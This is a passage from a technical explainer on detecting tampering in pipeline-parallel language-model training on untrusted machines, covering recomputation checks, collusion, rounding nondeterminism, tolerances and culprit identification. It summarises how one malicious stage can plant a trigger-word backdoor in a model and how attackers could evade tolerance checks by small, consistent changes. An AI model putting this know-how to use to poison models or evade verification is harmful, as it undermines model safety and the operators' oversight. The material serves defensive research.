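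When every worker in such a run checks the stage before it, as Lu and colleagues propose, random routing limits how often an attacker who controls workers in two consecutive stages can tamper, but doesn't make the attacker more likely to be caught. If the attacker controls one of the fifteen workers in stage 2 and one of the fifteen in stage 3, only about one microbatch in 225 passes through both. But the attacker can see where the stage 2 worker is sending each output and choose to tamper only when the recipient is the stage 3 worker they control, so the false activations pass unnoticed.

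The participants must also be unable to choose the checker. In *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022), the customer and the contractor jointly commit to a random verifier, so neither can pick an accomplice. The scheme also rewards contractors and verifiers who report each other. These measures make collusion between strangers very unlikely. They are less effective when one person owns both machines, because that person would have to report their own fraud to collect the reward. In Lu and colleagues' setting, selecting a checker at random is simple because everyone already has to trust the initiator.

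### More than one checker

Extra checkers reduce the risk quickly if one objection is enough to stop the iteration. Suppose three of the fifteen workers in a stage are malicious and one of them tampers. The probability that a single random checker is an accomplice is 2/14, or about 14 percent. The probability that two checkers are both accomplices is 1/91, or about 1 percent. With three checkers, at least one must be honest.

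A majority vote would be much weaker than acting on a single objection. With two checkers and the original worker voting, the attacker needs only one accomplice among the checkers, which happens 27 percent of the time. However, acting on a single objection lets one malicious checker interrupt the run with false alerts, so the initiator needs some way to settle disputes.

Other systems also rely on at least one participant being honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) has a client give the same machine-learning job to several untrusted providers, and guarantees the correct result if at least one of them is honest. When the providers disagree, an arbitration procedure decides who is right. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for running trained models on untrusted machines, assumes one honest verifier, who can submit a mathematical proof of the error that overrides the reports of a whole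 coalition.

If at most s machines are malicious, having s + 1 machines compute the same result is enough to reveal tampering, because at least one of them is honest. Correcting the error without arbitration takes more computations. *DRACO* (2018) shows that, in data-parallel training, recovering the true sum of the gradients in every iteration requires at least 2s + 1 times the normal number of gradient computations.

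In a single pipeline, the natural way to add a checker is to give each device copies of the two stages before it. Device 5 would then recompute stages 3 and 4, using a₂ from a second, longer link. A false activation would get through only if three consecutive devices were malicious, so two attackers could never succeed. Three attackers placed at random among six middle stages would succeed in four of the twenty possible arrangements (20 percent), compared with 80 percent when each device holds one copy.

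*Bamboo* considers the same extension for crashes but limits each device to one copy. Running copies of several stages would take much longer than the idle gaps in the pipeline allow, and each device would have to wait for outputs from several others.

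## Checking gradients and keeping the copied layers identical

The forward check covers the activations that stages send each other but not the gradients, and it works only while the copied layers stay identical to the originals. Lu and colleagues say little about either point. They write that the backward pass "mirrors the forward propagation" with the data moving the other way, and that the copies "remain identical throughout the entire training process", but they do not explain how to keep them identical. The two problems are linked because the calculation that checks a gradient also produces what a device needs to update its copy.

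### What a gradient check needs

The activation gradient that device 3 should send back is

g₃ = J₃ᵀ g₄, where J₃ = ∂a₃/∂a₂.

J₃ is the Jacobian of stage 3, a table of slopes that shows how each number in the stage's input affects each number in its output. Multiplying by its transpose, J₃ᵀ, turns derivatives with respect to the output into derivatives with respect to the input. For an activation of 4,096 tokens with 5,120 numbers each, the table would have more than 400 trillion entries, so training software doesn't build it. The software computes the product J₃ᵀ g₄ directly by working backward through the layers one at a time.

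The slopes depend on the stage's weights and usually on its input. In the earlier example with single numbers, stage 3 multiplied its input by 4, so its slope was always 4. If it squared its input instead, the slope would be 26 for an input of 13 and 24 for an input of 12. With g₄ = 2, the correct g₃ would be 52, and a checker that used 12 by mistake would get 48 and reject the correct gradient.

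A checker therefore needs the stage's input a₂, the stage's weights θ₃ and the gradient the stage received, g₄. It first has to run the copied layers forward on a₂, because the backward calculation uses intermediate results from inside the stage. A device that has just checked the activation already has these results and can keep them.

The checker must not rely on device 3 for g₄, because device 3 could make it up, just as it could make up an input in the forward pass. Device 4 instead sends g₄ to the checker over a skip-level link, the same remedy as in the forward pass.

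If the gradient check mirrored the forward check exactly, device 2 would be the checker, since it receives g₃. But in Lu and colleagues' design, each device copies the stage before it, so device 2 does not have stage 3's layers, which it would need for the check. The operator has to add more copies or divide the work differently.

### Where to keep the copy

A single copy of stage 3 on either neighbour is enough to check both passes, provided that the device holding it can send one of its results to the other neighbour for comparison. Giving each device a copy of the next stage as well as the previous one is more than necessary. Device 3 would then hold its own layers, a copy of stage 2 for checking activations and a copy of stage 4 for checking gradients. The table shows both arrangements, which follow from the formulas and are not in Lu and colleagues' paper.

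| To check stage 3 | Copy on device 4 | Copy on device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the input a₂ | Device 2, over the skip-level link | Device 2's own output |
| Comparison of a₃ | Device 4 compares | Device 2 sends its result to device 4, which compares |
| Source of the gradient g₄ | Device 4's own result | Device 4, over the skip-level link |
| Comparison of g₃ | Device 4 sends its result to device 2, which compares | Device 2 compares |

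Keeping the copy on device 4 works well with Lu and colleagues' forward check. After that check, device 4 already has a₂ and the copied layers, and it computes g₄ itself in the backward pass, so it can compute the correct g₃ without receiving anything more. Device 2 has to compare this result with the g₃ that device 3 sent, because device 4 never receives device 3's version.

*Bamboo* keeps the copy on device 2. The paper considers both placements and notes the same symmetry: a copy on the previous device has its forward input but needs a gradient from a later device, and a copy on the next device has the gradient but needs the forward input.

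Both arrangements add two transfers for each checked stage and microbatch, each the size of an activation gradient. An activation gradient is the same size as the activation that crossed the same boundary, about 50 megabytes in an example from *The Life of a Token* (2026). If honest devices get exactly the same bits, a hash can replace the result sent for comparison, which leaves one full transfer.

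The guarantee is also the same as in the forward pass. If device 3 is malicious and both its neighbours are honest, the true a₂ and g₄ reach the device with the copy, and device 2 has both the true g₃ and the one device 3 sent. Two adjacent malicious devices can still defeat the check. For instance, if device 4 has the copy, devices 3 and 4 could send device 2 the same false gradient.

Exact comparison would expose two attacks that Dolatabadi and colleagues' statistical monitor never caught: reversing all the signs in a gradient and flipping some at random. Both did only mild damage. The monitor probably missed them because an activation gradient has similar numbers of positive and negative values, so changing signs hardly alters its statistics. A recomputed gradient would differ from the tampered one in every value whose sign had changed.

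In *Bamboo*'s tests, running the backward copy in every iteration raised the extra training time from 10–20 percent to 64–72 percent. *Bamboo* avoids most of this by running it only after a machine has disappeared. Tampering gives no such signal, so a checker can't wait for one before running the backward copy.

### Updating the copy

When device 3 updates its weights with the weight gradient w₃ at the end of a batch, the copy has to change in exactly the same way. Like g₃, w₃ depends only on a₂, θ₃ and g₄, so a device that runs the backward pass through its copied layers gets both g₃ for the check and w₃ for the update. It adds up w₃ over the batch's microbatches and takes the same optimizer step as device 3.

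Lu and colleagues do not mention that, as a result, an operator who wants to check only activations must still run the backward calculation on every copy. Without it, the copies are out of date after a single update.

Their recovery method suggests that they intended each device to update its own copy. When the run bypasses two stages after an alert, they freeze the stage just before the gap, whose copy is on one of the bypassed devices. Freezing that stage would be unnecessary if the original sent its new weights to the copy, since it could send them after the bypass.

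The optimizer's state has to match too. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)w and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)w².

Here w is the latest gradient, and β₁ and β₂ are constants that set how slowly the averages change. The size of each step depends on the ratio of m to the square root of v. Two copies with equal weights and equal gradients can still end up with different weights after an update if their averages differ. Suppose a simpler optimizer keeps only the first average, with a β₁ of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the weight is 1 and the gradient is 0.2. The weight becomes 0.989 if m was 0.1 before the update, and 0.998 if m was 0.

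Arun and colleagues, whose system Verde settles disputes between providers, treat the weights and the optimizer state together as the state of a training run. If the optimizer keeps two averages for each weight, a complete copy of this state holds three numbers per weight.

*OVIG* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced training, lists what else an auditor needs to replay a run: the order of the batches, the update rule, the numerical settings and the random choices. If a pipeline clips gradients based on the size of the whole model's gradient, the scaling factor depends on every stage, so each copy needs the same factor as its original. A malicious stage could also report an enormous gradient to shrink every stage's update. The device with the copy can catch this because it has computed that stage's weight gradient itself.

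Lu and colleagues avoided random choices by switching dropout off, but they could probably have kept it. Computers generate such choices from a starting number called a seed, so two devices with the same seed and generator make the same choices. The initiator should issue the seeds so that a suspect can't pick one to its advantage. It should also tie each seed to a particular microbatch and layer, because if a device drew all its choices from one long random sequence, repeating a single microbatch would make its later choices differ from its partner's.

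With an asynchronous schedule, the copy also has to keep older weights. In PipeDream, a well-known asynchronous schedule, each stage runs the backward pass with the same weights it used in the forward pass, according to *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (2026). In the five-stage pipeline, the copy of stage 2 would need up to three old versions of its weights in addition to the current one.

In runs with many workers per stage, the update uses the average of all their weight gradients. A checker has recomputed only the microbatches that passed through it, so it has to receive this average from outside. A malicious worker can therefore contribute a false weight gradient that causes every original and copy to make the same wrong update and still match.

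Robust averaging is one defence against this, and recomputation is another. The checkers have already calculated the true weight gradients for the microbatches they handled, and the sum of their results should equal what the worker contributed.

### Why the suspect cannot supply the weights

Having device 3 send its new weights to device 4 after every update would defeat the check, although it would be much simpler. The output condition shows only that an output agrees with the weights in the copy, so it cannot show that those weights are right if they come from device 3, the device being checked.

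In the earlier example, stage 3 multiplies by 4. Suppose device 3 changes the weight to 5 and sends it to device 4. Both devices then compute 65 from the input 13, so the activation check passes. The gradient check also passes, because both devices use a slope of 5. If device 4 had updated its own copy, it would have computed 52 and raised an alert.

Sending weight gradients instead of weights is no safer. If the optimizer subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, and the learning rate is 0.1, device 3 could also move the copy from 4 to 5 by reporting a gradient of −10.

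Copying weights is also slow. If an 8.6-billion-weight model is split into seven equal stages, each stage's weights take up about 4.9 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Sending them over a 200-megabit-per-second connection would take more than three minutes, and three times as long with the optimizer state.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot alter, keeps the weights and the optimizer state. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the trusted environment uses them to update the weights and sends the new weights back. The weights therefore never come from the untrusted GPU. In a pipeline spread over the internet, though, the initiator would have to send every stage its weights in every iteration.

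A checker can safely use a suspect's weights if it can verify that they follow from earlier, trusted ones. In *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying finished training runs, the person training the model saves the weights, optimizer state and batch list at the start of each segment, and the weights at its end. They publish a hash of these records before segments are chosen at random for a verifier to rerun. If someone altered the weights during a segment, an honest rerun from its start will not reproduce the weights recorded at its end. For this to work on a pipeline stage, someone must also confirm that each segment starts with the weights from the end of the previous one. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the weights between segments.

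This matters in an open run because machines can leave at any time. If device 4 drops out of a single pipeline, device 3 may hold the only remaining set of stage 3's weights, so device 4's replacement has to copy them from device 3, the suspect. Device 4 can prevent device 3 from substituting different weights by sending the initiator a hash of its own copy after every update. The replacement then downloads the weights and optimizer state from device 3 and compares their hash with the last one from device 4. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the weights and optimizer state of a one-billion-weight model took about 2.5 seconds on an Apple M3 computer.

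A hash from device 3 itself would prove much less, because device 3 could hash an unaltered set of weights and compute with an altered one. Comparing hashes from both devices still helps catch accidental differences early.

Such differences are likely, because rounding differences between graphics cards carry over from one update to the next. Arun and colleagues' software gives identical results on different cards, but only when each program runs on a single GPU, and they leave averaging gradients between machines to future work. Copying device 3's weights to device 4 now and then would correct the drift, but it would also copy any alteration that device 3 had made since the last correction.

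### A backdoor in one stage's weights

Ersoy and colleagues show that this is a practical danger. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, on financial questions and answers, with its sixteen layers split into four equal stages. The attacker controlled only the second stage and could not see the model's input or output text. By altering that stage's weights during fine-tuning, the attacker tried to make the finished model answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word.

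With the trigger word, the model gave unsafe answers to 94 percent of the harmful requests. A model fine-tuned without the attack did so for about 20 percent, since ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened its safety training. The validation loss, measured on held-out financial text, was almost the same with and without the attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60 percent of the requests. These results come from one model and one dataset, and the researchers tried only the second stage.

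Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post from the company where some of the researchers work, concludes that defences based on training metrics may give no protection against this attack. A copy that takes its weights from the suspect would not detect it either, because the second stage computes its activations and gradients correctly from its altered weights, so every message would match.

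Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defence, but it is possible to work out what an independently updated copy would do. Write Δ for the difference that the attacker has introduced into the weights of stage 2. For a small Δ, the stage's output differs from the copy's by roughly

(∂a₂/∂θ₂) Δ.

An exact comparison finds a mismatch on the first microbatch after the alteration, unless the difference happens to be zero for the text being processed. It does so even if the text doesn't contain the trigger word and the validation loss doesn't change.

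If the check allows for rounding differences, the attacker could begin with changes too small to detect. But the copy does not adopt these changes, so the difference between the two sets of weights grows. For the backdoor to work, that difference would have to become large enough to change the model's behaviour. A change of this size may also affect ordinary text, since validation loss jumped when Ersoy and colleagues made the whole alteration at once. An independent copy would therefore probably expose the backdoor well before it was complete, although nobody has measured the difference in activations.

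Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* that honest training can wear a backdoor away, and that rechecking only 10 percent of the steps was enough to suppress backdoors. In their setting, the model's owner picks a trainer at random for each step, and that trainer updates the entire model, so a backdoor fades while honest trainers take their turns. In a single pipeline, however, the same device makes every update to its stage, so an attacker can keep renewing the alteration.

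Seddik and colleagues also assume that trainers do not know when the run will end, since an attacker who knew could wait until the last few steps to tamper. But a device holding a pipeline stage finds out that the run has ended, because the initiator has to collect the finished weights from it. Device 3 could compute honestly through the whole run, pass every check on its activations and gradients, and then hand over different weights.

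Checking messages cannot prevent a device from handing over altered weights for stage 3. But device 4 has its own complete copy of those weights, so the initiator can detect the change by collecting both copies and comparing them before assembling the model. This works only if at least one of the two devices is honest, because two devices that belong to the same attacker can hand over the same altered weights.

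## Telling tampering from rounding differences between devices

All of these comparisons rely on honest devices getting identical results, but different graphics cards usually don't. Lu and colleagues test whether values are equal, yet they ran their experiments on a mix of A40, V100, RTX 3090 and Quadro RTX 5000 cards, where honest work would probably fail the output condition. The input condition avoids this problem because it compares two copies of the same transmitted numbers.

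### Why honest devices disagree

A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant digits times a power of two, and it rounds after almost every operation. A common format for training, bfloat16, keeps eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

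In the first case, 257 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 256 both times. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format and round to 16 bits at the end, which makes the differences smaller and rarer but does not remove them.

Every number in an activation depends on sums of thousands of products. A GPU splits each sum among many processing units and then combines the partial sums. Cards with different numbers of units split the work differently. The software also chooses kernels (programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU) based on the card and the shape of the data. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 32 questions in a deterministic mode. It repeated its answers exactly when it processed the questions one at a time, but three answers changed when it processed them in batches of four. A checker therefore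 has to use the same microbatch size as the device it is checking.

Even a single card can give different results when it repeats the same computation, especially in the backward pass, where some kernels let many threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. *DASH* (2026) reports gradient differences of about 0.0001 between repeated runs of the same backward pass. In the tests of *FoldAttention* (2026), nondeterministic attention kernels reproduced their own gradients exactly for at most 8 percent of the data shapes. Requiring gradients to match exactly would therefore raise false alarms even between two cards of the same model, unless both ran deterministic kernels.

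An exact comparison fails if even one number differs. An activation of 4,096 tokens with 5,120 numbers each contains about 21 million numbers. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of differing, the chance that all of them agreed would be less than one in a billion.

### Making the results identical

The easiest way to get identical results is to recompute each stage on the same model of accelerator as the original run, with the same software and deterministic kernels. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of bfloat16 fine-tuning under these conditions for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

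Deterministic kernels no longer have to slow training much. The deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, two widely used attention kernels, take 24 and 19 percent longer than their ordinary modes, but *FoldAttention* keeps a full training step of a one-billion-weight model within 0.5 percent of the nondeterministic time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead from using kernels that are deterministic and independent of batch size throughout a frontier model. But *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20 percent of matrix-multiplication speed from removing the dependence on batch size.

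An open run has to work with whatever cards people contribute. Its operator could put matching cards in neighbouring stages, but that would restrict the random assignment of stages that makes collusion harder. A deterministic mode does not help when the cards differ because, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, it makes one machine repeat its own results but does not ensure that different machines agree.

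Arun and colleagues get the same results on different GPUs by fixing the order of operations. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum of products. Their library, RepOps, lets a GPU compute many of these sums at once, but adds the products within each sum one after another, in the same order on every GPU. The version they tested runs on NVIDIA GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic and is limited to one GPU at a time. The single-GPU limit matters less in a pipeline than in other distributed training, because a stage usually fits on one GPU, so its sums aren't split across machines.

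Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the same company, Gensyn, used RepOps to train an entire model of 1.6 billion weights. They extended it to Apple's GPUs and to ordinary processors, which required agreement on more than order:

- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. RepOps always uses two.
- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. RepOps replaces them everywhere.
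- Different makers' random-number generators produce different sequences from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position, so dropout also matches.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets the order of operations vary between devices and tries to remove the resulting differences by rounding. Both devices compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each layer. The differences are in the last few digits of the 64-bit results, so the rounded numbers nearly always match. They don't match when the two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounded to whole numbers. The device that trains the model therefore logs its rounding directions, and the checker follows the log wherever the two might round differently.

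When Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, the checker needed only about 21 corrections per step. But the trainer could not know in advance which log entries the checker would need, so each step of 512 tokens produced a log of about 20 megabytes after compression. Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the differences between devices stay within the extra digits. A malicious trainer can also falsify the log, though a false entry moves a number only to the next 32-bit value. Srivastava and colleagues argue that such small changes would not let an attacker plant a backdoor of their choice, but they leave the full effect of this manipulation to future work.

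Neither approach suits the newest low-precision formats, in which different makers' chips round intermediate results differently even when the order is the same. Rhyner and colleagues avoid intermediate rounding in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. The products in an MXFP4 sum are whole multiples of a common unit, and a 32-bit floating-point total can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, exactly. If aₖ and bₖ are the whole numbers to be multiplied, and

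Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

then no partial sum ever needs rounding, whatever the order, provided that the unit itself is not extremely large or small. On web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 percent of matrix-multiplication outputs. Their system tests for this with cheap upper bounds and uses slower exact methods where the bounds fail or rarely succeed.

With this system, an AMD card and an NVIDIA card trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and ended with identical weights and optimizer states. In ordinary 4-bit training on the same two cards, the losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75 percent and a maximum of 13 percent on web text. Both were datacenter cards, so the result does not yet cover the consumer hardware used in most open runs.

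| Method | Devices that agree | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues, 32-bit | Different NVIDIA cards | 67% on an A100, 374% on a T4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, 64-bit rounded to 32-bit | Three types of NVIDIA card | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the checker |
| Donaghy and colleagues, mixed 8-bit and 16-bit | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 420–580% |
| Rhyner and colleagues, 4-bit | One AMD and one NVIDIA datacenter card | 12–61% at larger input sizes |

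The percentages have different baselines. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training. The figure for Donaghy and colleagues comes from Rhyner and colleagues, who compared against bfloat16 training, which is much faster than 32-bit. Rhyner and colleagues measured their own system's overhead against 4-bit training without exact sums. At the larger input sizes, their system was still as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training or up to 1.24 times faster.

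The gap between the A100 and the T4, an older card with less memory, is a particular problem for a pipeline. Every microbatch passes through every stage, so one card that RepOps slows almost fivefold could delay all the others.

### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to let every device use its fastest kernels and accept results that are close enough. The validators in IOTA compare activations by cosine similarity, according to Quinque and colleagues. For two lists of numbers a and b,

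cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squares. If b is a multiplied by a positive number, that number cancels and the similarity is exactly 1. If b is −a, the similarity is −1. If b is a plus independent noise a tenth as long as a, then the noise contributes almost nothing to a · b but makes b longer by a factor of √1.01. The similarity is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

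Another common measure is the relative distance, ‖a − b‖ / ‖a‖. The table compares the two, assuming the altered numbers are of typical size.

| What the device sends | Cosine similarity | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true value times 1,000 | 1 | 999 |
| The true value with every sign reversed | −1 | 2 |
| The true value plus noise a tenth as long | 0.995 | 0.1 |
| The true value with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0.98 | 0.2 |
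| The true value with one of 4,096 token vectors reversed | 0.9995 | 0.03 |
| All zeros | Undefined | 1 |

Cosine similarity alone is a poor test of gradients. An attacker could multiply one microbatch's gradient by 1,000, making it outweigh the rest of the batch, without lowering its cosine similarity. Small drops in similarity can also matter. A threshold of 0.97 would accept activations with 1 percent of their signs flipped, a change that more than doubled perplexity in Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiment.

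Averaging over a whole activation hides changes to single tokens, which may be all a backdoor needs. Comparing each token's vector separately solves this. An all-zero vector needs its own rule because computing its similarity gives 0/0, which is NaN ("not a number") in floating-point arithmetic. Any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than a number is false, so a program that only rejects similarities below 0.99 would accept all zeros, the most destructive attack on activations in that experiment.

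Detecting tampering also requires choosing a threshold. *PoTS* (2025), a method for auditing training, compares the trainer's weights with the auditor's and sets its threshold from a quantile of the distances between the auditor's own randomized runs. In a pipeline, the quantile has to be extreme because each batch goes through many checks. Three forward checks on each of four microbatches make twelve per batch, so if 1 percent of honest results failed, about 11 percent of batches would have a false alarm. If only one in a million honest results failed, the chance of any false alarm in 3,000 batches would be under 4 percent.

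### Tolerances from error bounds

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, derive a tolerance for each operator, meaning a single step such as a matrix multiplication. If s is the exact sum of n numbers xᵢ and ŝ is the computed sum, then in the worst case

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ Σ |xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. For 5,120 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and γ is about 0.0003. With a running total in bfloat16, u would be 1/256 and (n − 1)u about 20, so the formula would give no bound at all.

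Rounding errors partly cancel, so real differences are much smaller than the worst case. Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound, which grows with the square root of n and is about 18 times tighter in this example. They set a third kind of tolerance by running models on four types of NVIDIA card, recording how much each operator's results differed, and multiplying the largest differences by three. For language models, these measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds.

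An optimization algorithm then searched for changes within the tolerance that would make a model switch its prediction to a chosen alternative. On Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, it succeeded in up to 12.6 percent of attempts under the worst-case bound and up to 2.4 percent under the probabilistic one, depending on how unlikely the alternative was. It never succeeded under the measured thresholds, even when they were made three times looser. None of 1,000 honest runs caused a dispute, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, which would be too high for twelve checks per batch.

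These results are strong, but they concern single predictions in 32-bit arithmetic. During training, an attacker has many thousands of attempts, and their effects can accumulate. The thresholds also apply to individual operations, while a device that checks stage 3 receives only the output of the whole stage. Either device 3 would have to send its intermediate results too, or the training operator would have to measure a separate threshold for the stage's output.

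The number format may matter more than the choice of measure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that in bfloat16, harmful changes are within or near the range of differences between honest recomputations, so no threshold can catch them without many false alarms. In 32-bit arithmetic, the honest differences are orders of magnitude smaller than the smallest harmful changes. An operator who wants a safe tolerance may therefore have to give up the speed of 16-bit training, which weakens the main argument for allowing a tolerance instead of requiring exact agreement.

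### Compact fingerprints

Devices whose results agree only approximately cannot check them by comparing hashes, because a hash changes completely if a single bit differs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a fingerprint that tolerates rounding differences. Ong and colleagues observed that rounding hardly affects the largest numbers in an activation, while small ones, often left over when large numbers cancel, can be completely wrong. TOPLOC therefore records only the 128 largest numbers and their positions for every 32 tokens. It encodes them as a polynomial in 258 bytes, whereas the full activations for those tokens take 262 kilobytes in an eight-billion-weight Llama model.

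The verifier recomputes the activation and compares two parts of each recorded number: the exponent (the power of two) and the mantissa (the digits). In bfloat16, it rejects the result if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas, which range from 0 to 127, differ by a mean of more than 10 or a median of more than 8. In tests with different cards and attention kernels, honest results had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while an altered prompt caused at least 67 and a different model at least 125. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect.

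TOPLOC has worked in a real open run, but for checking text generation rather than training. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), untrusted machines generated the practice answers used to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Trusted validators checked the fingerprints, and trusted machines did the training. Producing the fingerprints slowed text generation by only about 1 percent.

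The same fingerprint would protect a pipeline much less. In INTELLECT-2, training uses the generated text, and the activations serve only as evidence that a machine ran the right model. In a pipeline, the next stage uses every number in the activation, but the fingerprint covers only the largest, about one in a thousand. An attacker could compute the activation honestly and then alter all but the largest numbers. The comparison that Ong and colleagues describe also covers exponents and mantissas but not signs. Taken literally, it would accept Lu and colleagues' forward attack, which reverses every sign.

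Device 4 doesn't need a fingerprint for the forward check because it already has all of a₃. A fingerprint would be more useful in the gradient check, where device 4 has to send its own g₃ to device 2 for comparison. The fingerprint would need signs and sample positions that device 3 could not predict when it sent its gradient.

### How small errors add up

Any tolerance allows some cheating. A participant might save compute by using an 8-bit format, for example, and Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and bfloat16 results. An attacker with a specific aim can do more by shifting values within the tolerance in the same direction at every step.

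Suppose each accepted gradient may be wrong by a fraction ε of its length, and all training steps have the same length. Rounding errors point in random directions, so after n steps they add up to about ε√n times the length of one step. An attacker can make all the errors point the same way, so that they add up to εn times that length.

| Tolerance ε | Honest errors after 10,000 steps | Attacker's errors after 10,000 steps |
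|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 steps | 10 steps |
| 10% | 10 steps | 1,000 steps |

In the second row, an attacker could take the equivalent of a thousand full training steps towards their own goal, even though the corresponding cosine similarity of about 0.995 looks like close agreement. The calculation leaves out the effect of early errors on later gradients, which could amplify or counteract the attack.

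Rounding differences between honest devices also make it hard to set a tolerance, because the copied layers keep drifting from the originals. Srivastava and colleagues found that the weights of models trained on different GPUs moved steadily further apart. A tolerance that suits the first thousand steps may therefore reject honest work later, while a wider one lets an attacker make larger changes undetected from the start.

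The operator could stop most of the drift by having both devices apply the same weight gradient. Device 3 would send w₃ to device 4, which would accept w₃ if it was close enough to device 4's own result. The optimizer updates each weight separately, without long sums, so the two copies would stay almost identical. But this passes device 3's errors into device 4's copy, where they can add up as in the table.

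Device 4 could look for such a push by keeping a running total of the differences between the two gradients. After 10,000 steps, a steady push would add up to 100 times as much as random errors of the same size. But rounding may also make two models of card differ consistently in one direction, so the operator would first have to measure how quickly the total grows between honest devices.

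## Identifying the tampering stage and continuing the run

A failed check shows the initiator that two results differ, but not which one is wrong. If device 4 of the five-stage pipeline raises an alert, Lu and colleagues consider three possible explanations. Device 3 may have sent a false pair of values. Device 2 may have sent the true a₂ to device 3 and a different value to device 4 over the skip-level link. Or device 4 may have received correct values and raised a false alert.

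Lu and colleagues treat all alerts alike, but the initiator can often shorten the list of suspects by checking which condition failed. If device 2 is the only attacker, device 3 computes correctly on whatever it received, so its reported input and its output still match. So if the output condition fails, device 2 cannot be the only attacker. The initiator can also rule out its own machines at the two ends of the pipeline.

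| Alert from | Suspects if the output condition failed | Suspects if the input condition failed |
|---|---|---|
| Device 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Device 4 | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Device 5 (trusted) | 4 | 3 or 4 |

The table applies when there is a single attacker and honest devices always agree. If a copy has drifted from its original, or the tolerance is too tight, every suspect may be honest.

### Routing activations through a trusted server

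Lu and colleagues rule out device 2 as a suspect in every case by adding a central server, which they assume nobody can attack. Each stage sends its output once, to the server instead of to other stages, and the server forwards a₂ and a₃ to device 4. Because device 2 sends only one copy, it can't send different values to different devices, so an alert from device 4 leaves only devices 3 and 4 as suspects.

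The server requires little extra trust, because the initiator already runs trusted machines at both ends and the server only forwards data. The traffic is a bigger problem. For each microbatch, the server receives four activations and sends seven: one to device 2 and two each to devices 3, 4 and 5. At 671 megabits per activation, as in the uncompressed 8.6-billion-weight model, sending all seven over a one-gigabit connection would take 4.7 seconds, and the backward pass would add more. The participants benefit, though, because device 3 uploads one activation instead of three, which matters on a home connection. The trainers in Pluralis-8B had a similar role.

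Dolatabadi and colleagues also put trusted machines between the stages, but have these machines test the values, so no participant can raise a false alert. A failed test points to the stage that sent the value. With Lu and colleagues' server, the initiator still has to decide which stage to believe.

Digital signatures could clear device 2 with much less traffic. A signature is a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can verify. In data-parallel training, Gorbunov and colleagues require participants to sign their messages and ban anyone who broadcasts two contradictory messages. In a pipeline, device 2 could sign a hash of a₂ and the microbatch's number, and device 3 could do the same for its reported input and output.

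If device 4 then reports that the input condition failed, it has to show the initiator two signed hashes that differ, one from device 2 and one from device 3. If it can't, the alert is false. Otherwise, device 3 has to show device 2's signature on the input that device 3 reported, which proves that device 2 sent two versions. If device 3 can't show that signature, it is the culprit. The initiator can therefore identify a single culprit without handling any activations. Signatures don't help when device 4 reports that nothing arrived, or when the output condition fails.

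### Repeating the iteration or bypassing the suspects

The simplest response to an alert is to repeat the iteration with the same data. This discards the work already done and leaves the later stages idle for longer, as Lu and colleagues point out. It also doesn't stop the attacker from tampering again. If the attacker tampers with a share r of all attempts, each completed iteration takes 1/(1 − r) attempts on average. That is two attempts when r is 0.5 and more than three when r is 0.7, and the run stops making progress if the attacker tampers every time.

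Lu and colleagues instead have the server bypass both suspected devices for that iteration. After an alert from device 4, the server sends a₂ directly to device 5, and the model runs without stages 3 and 4. This is possible because each layer of these language models adds a correction to its input, so a₂ has the same shape as a₄ and can replace it. The idea comes from stochastic depth, a technique that skips random layers during training.

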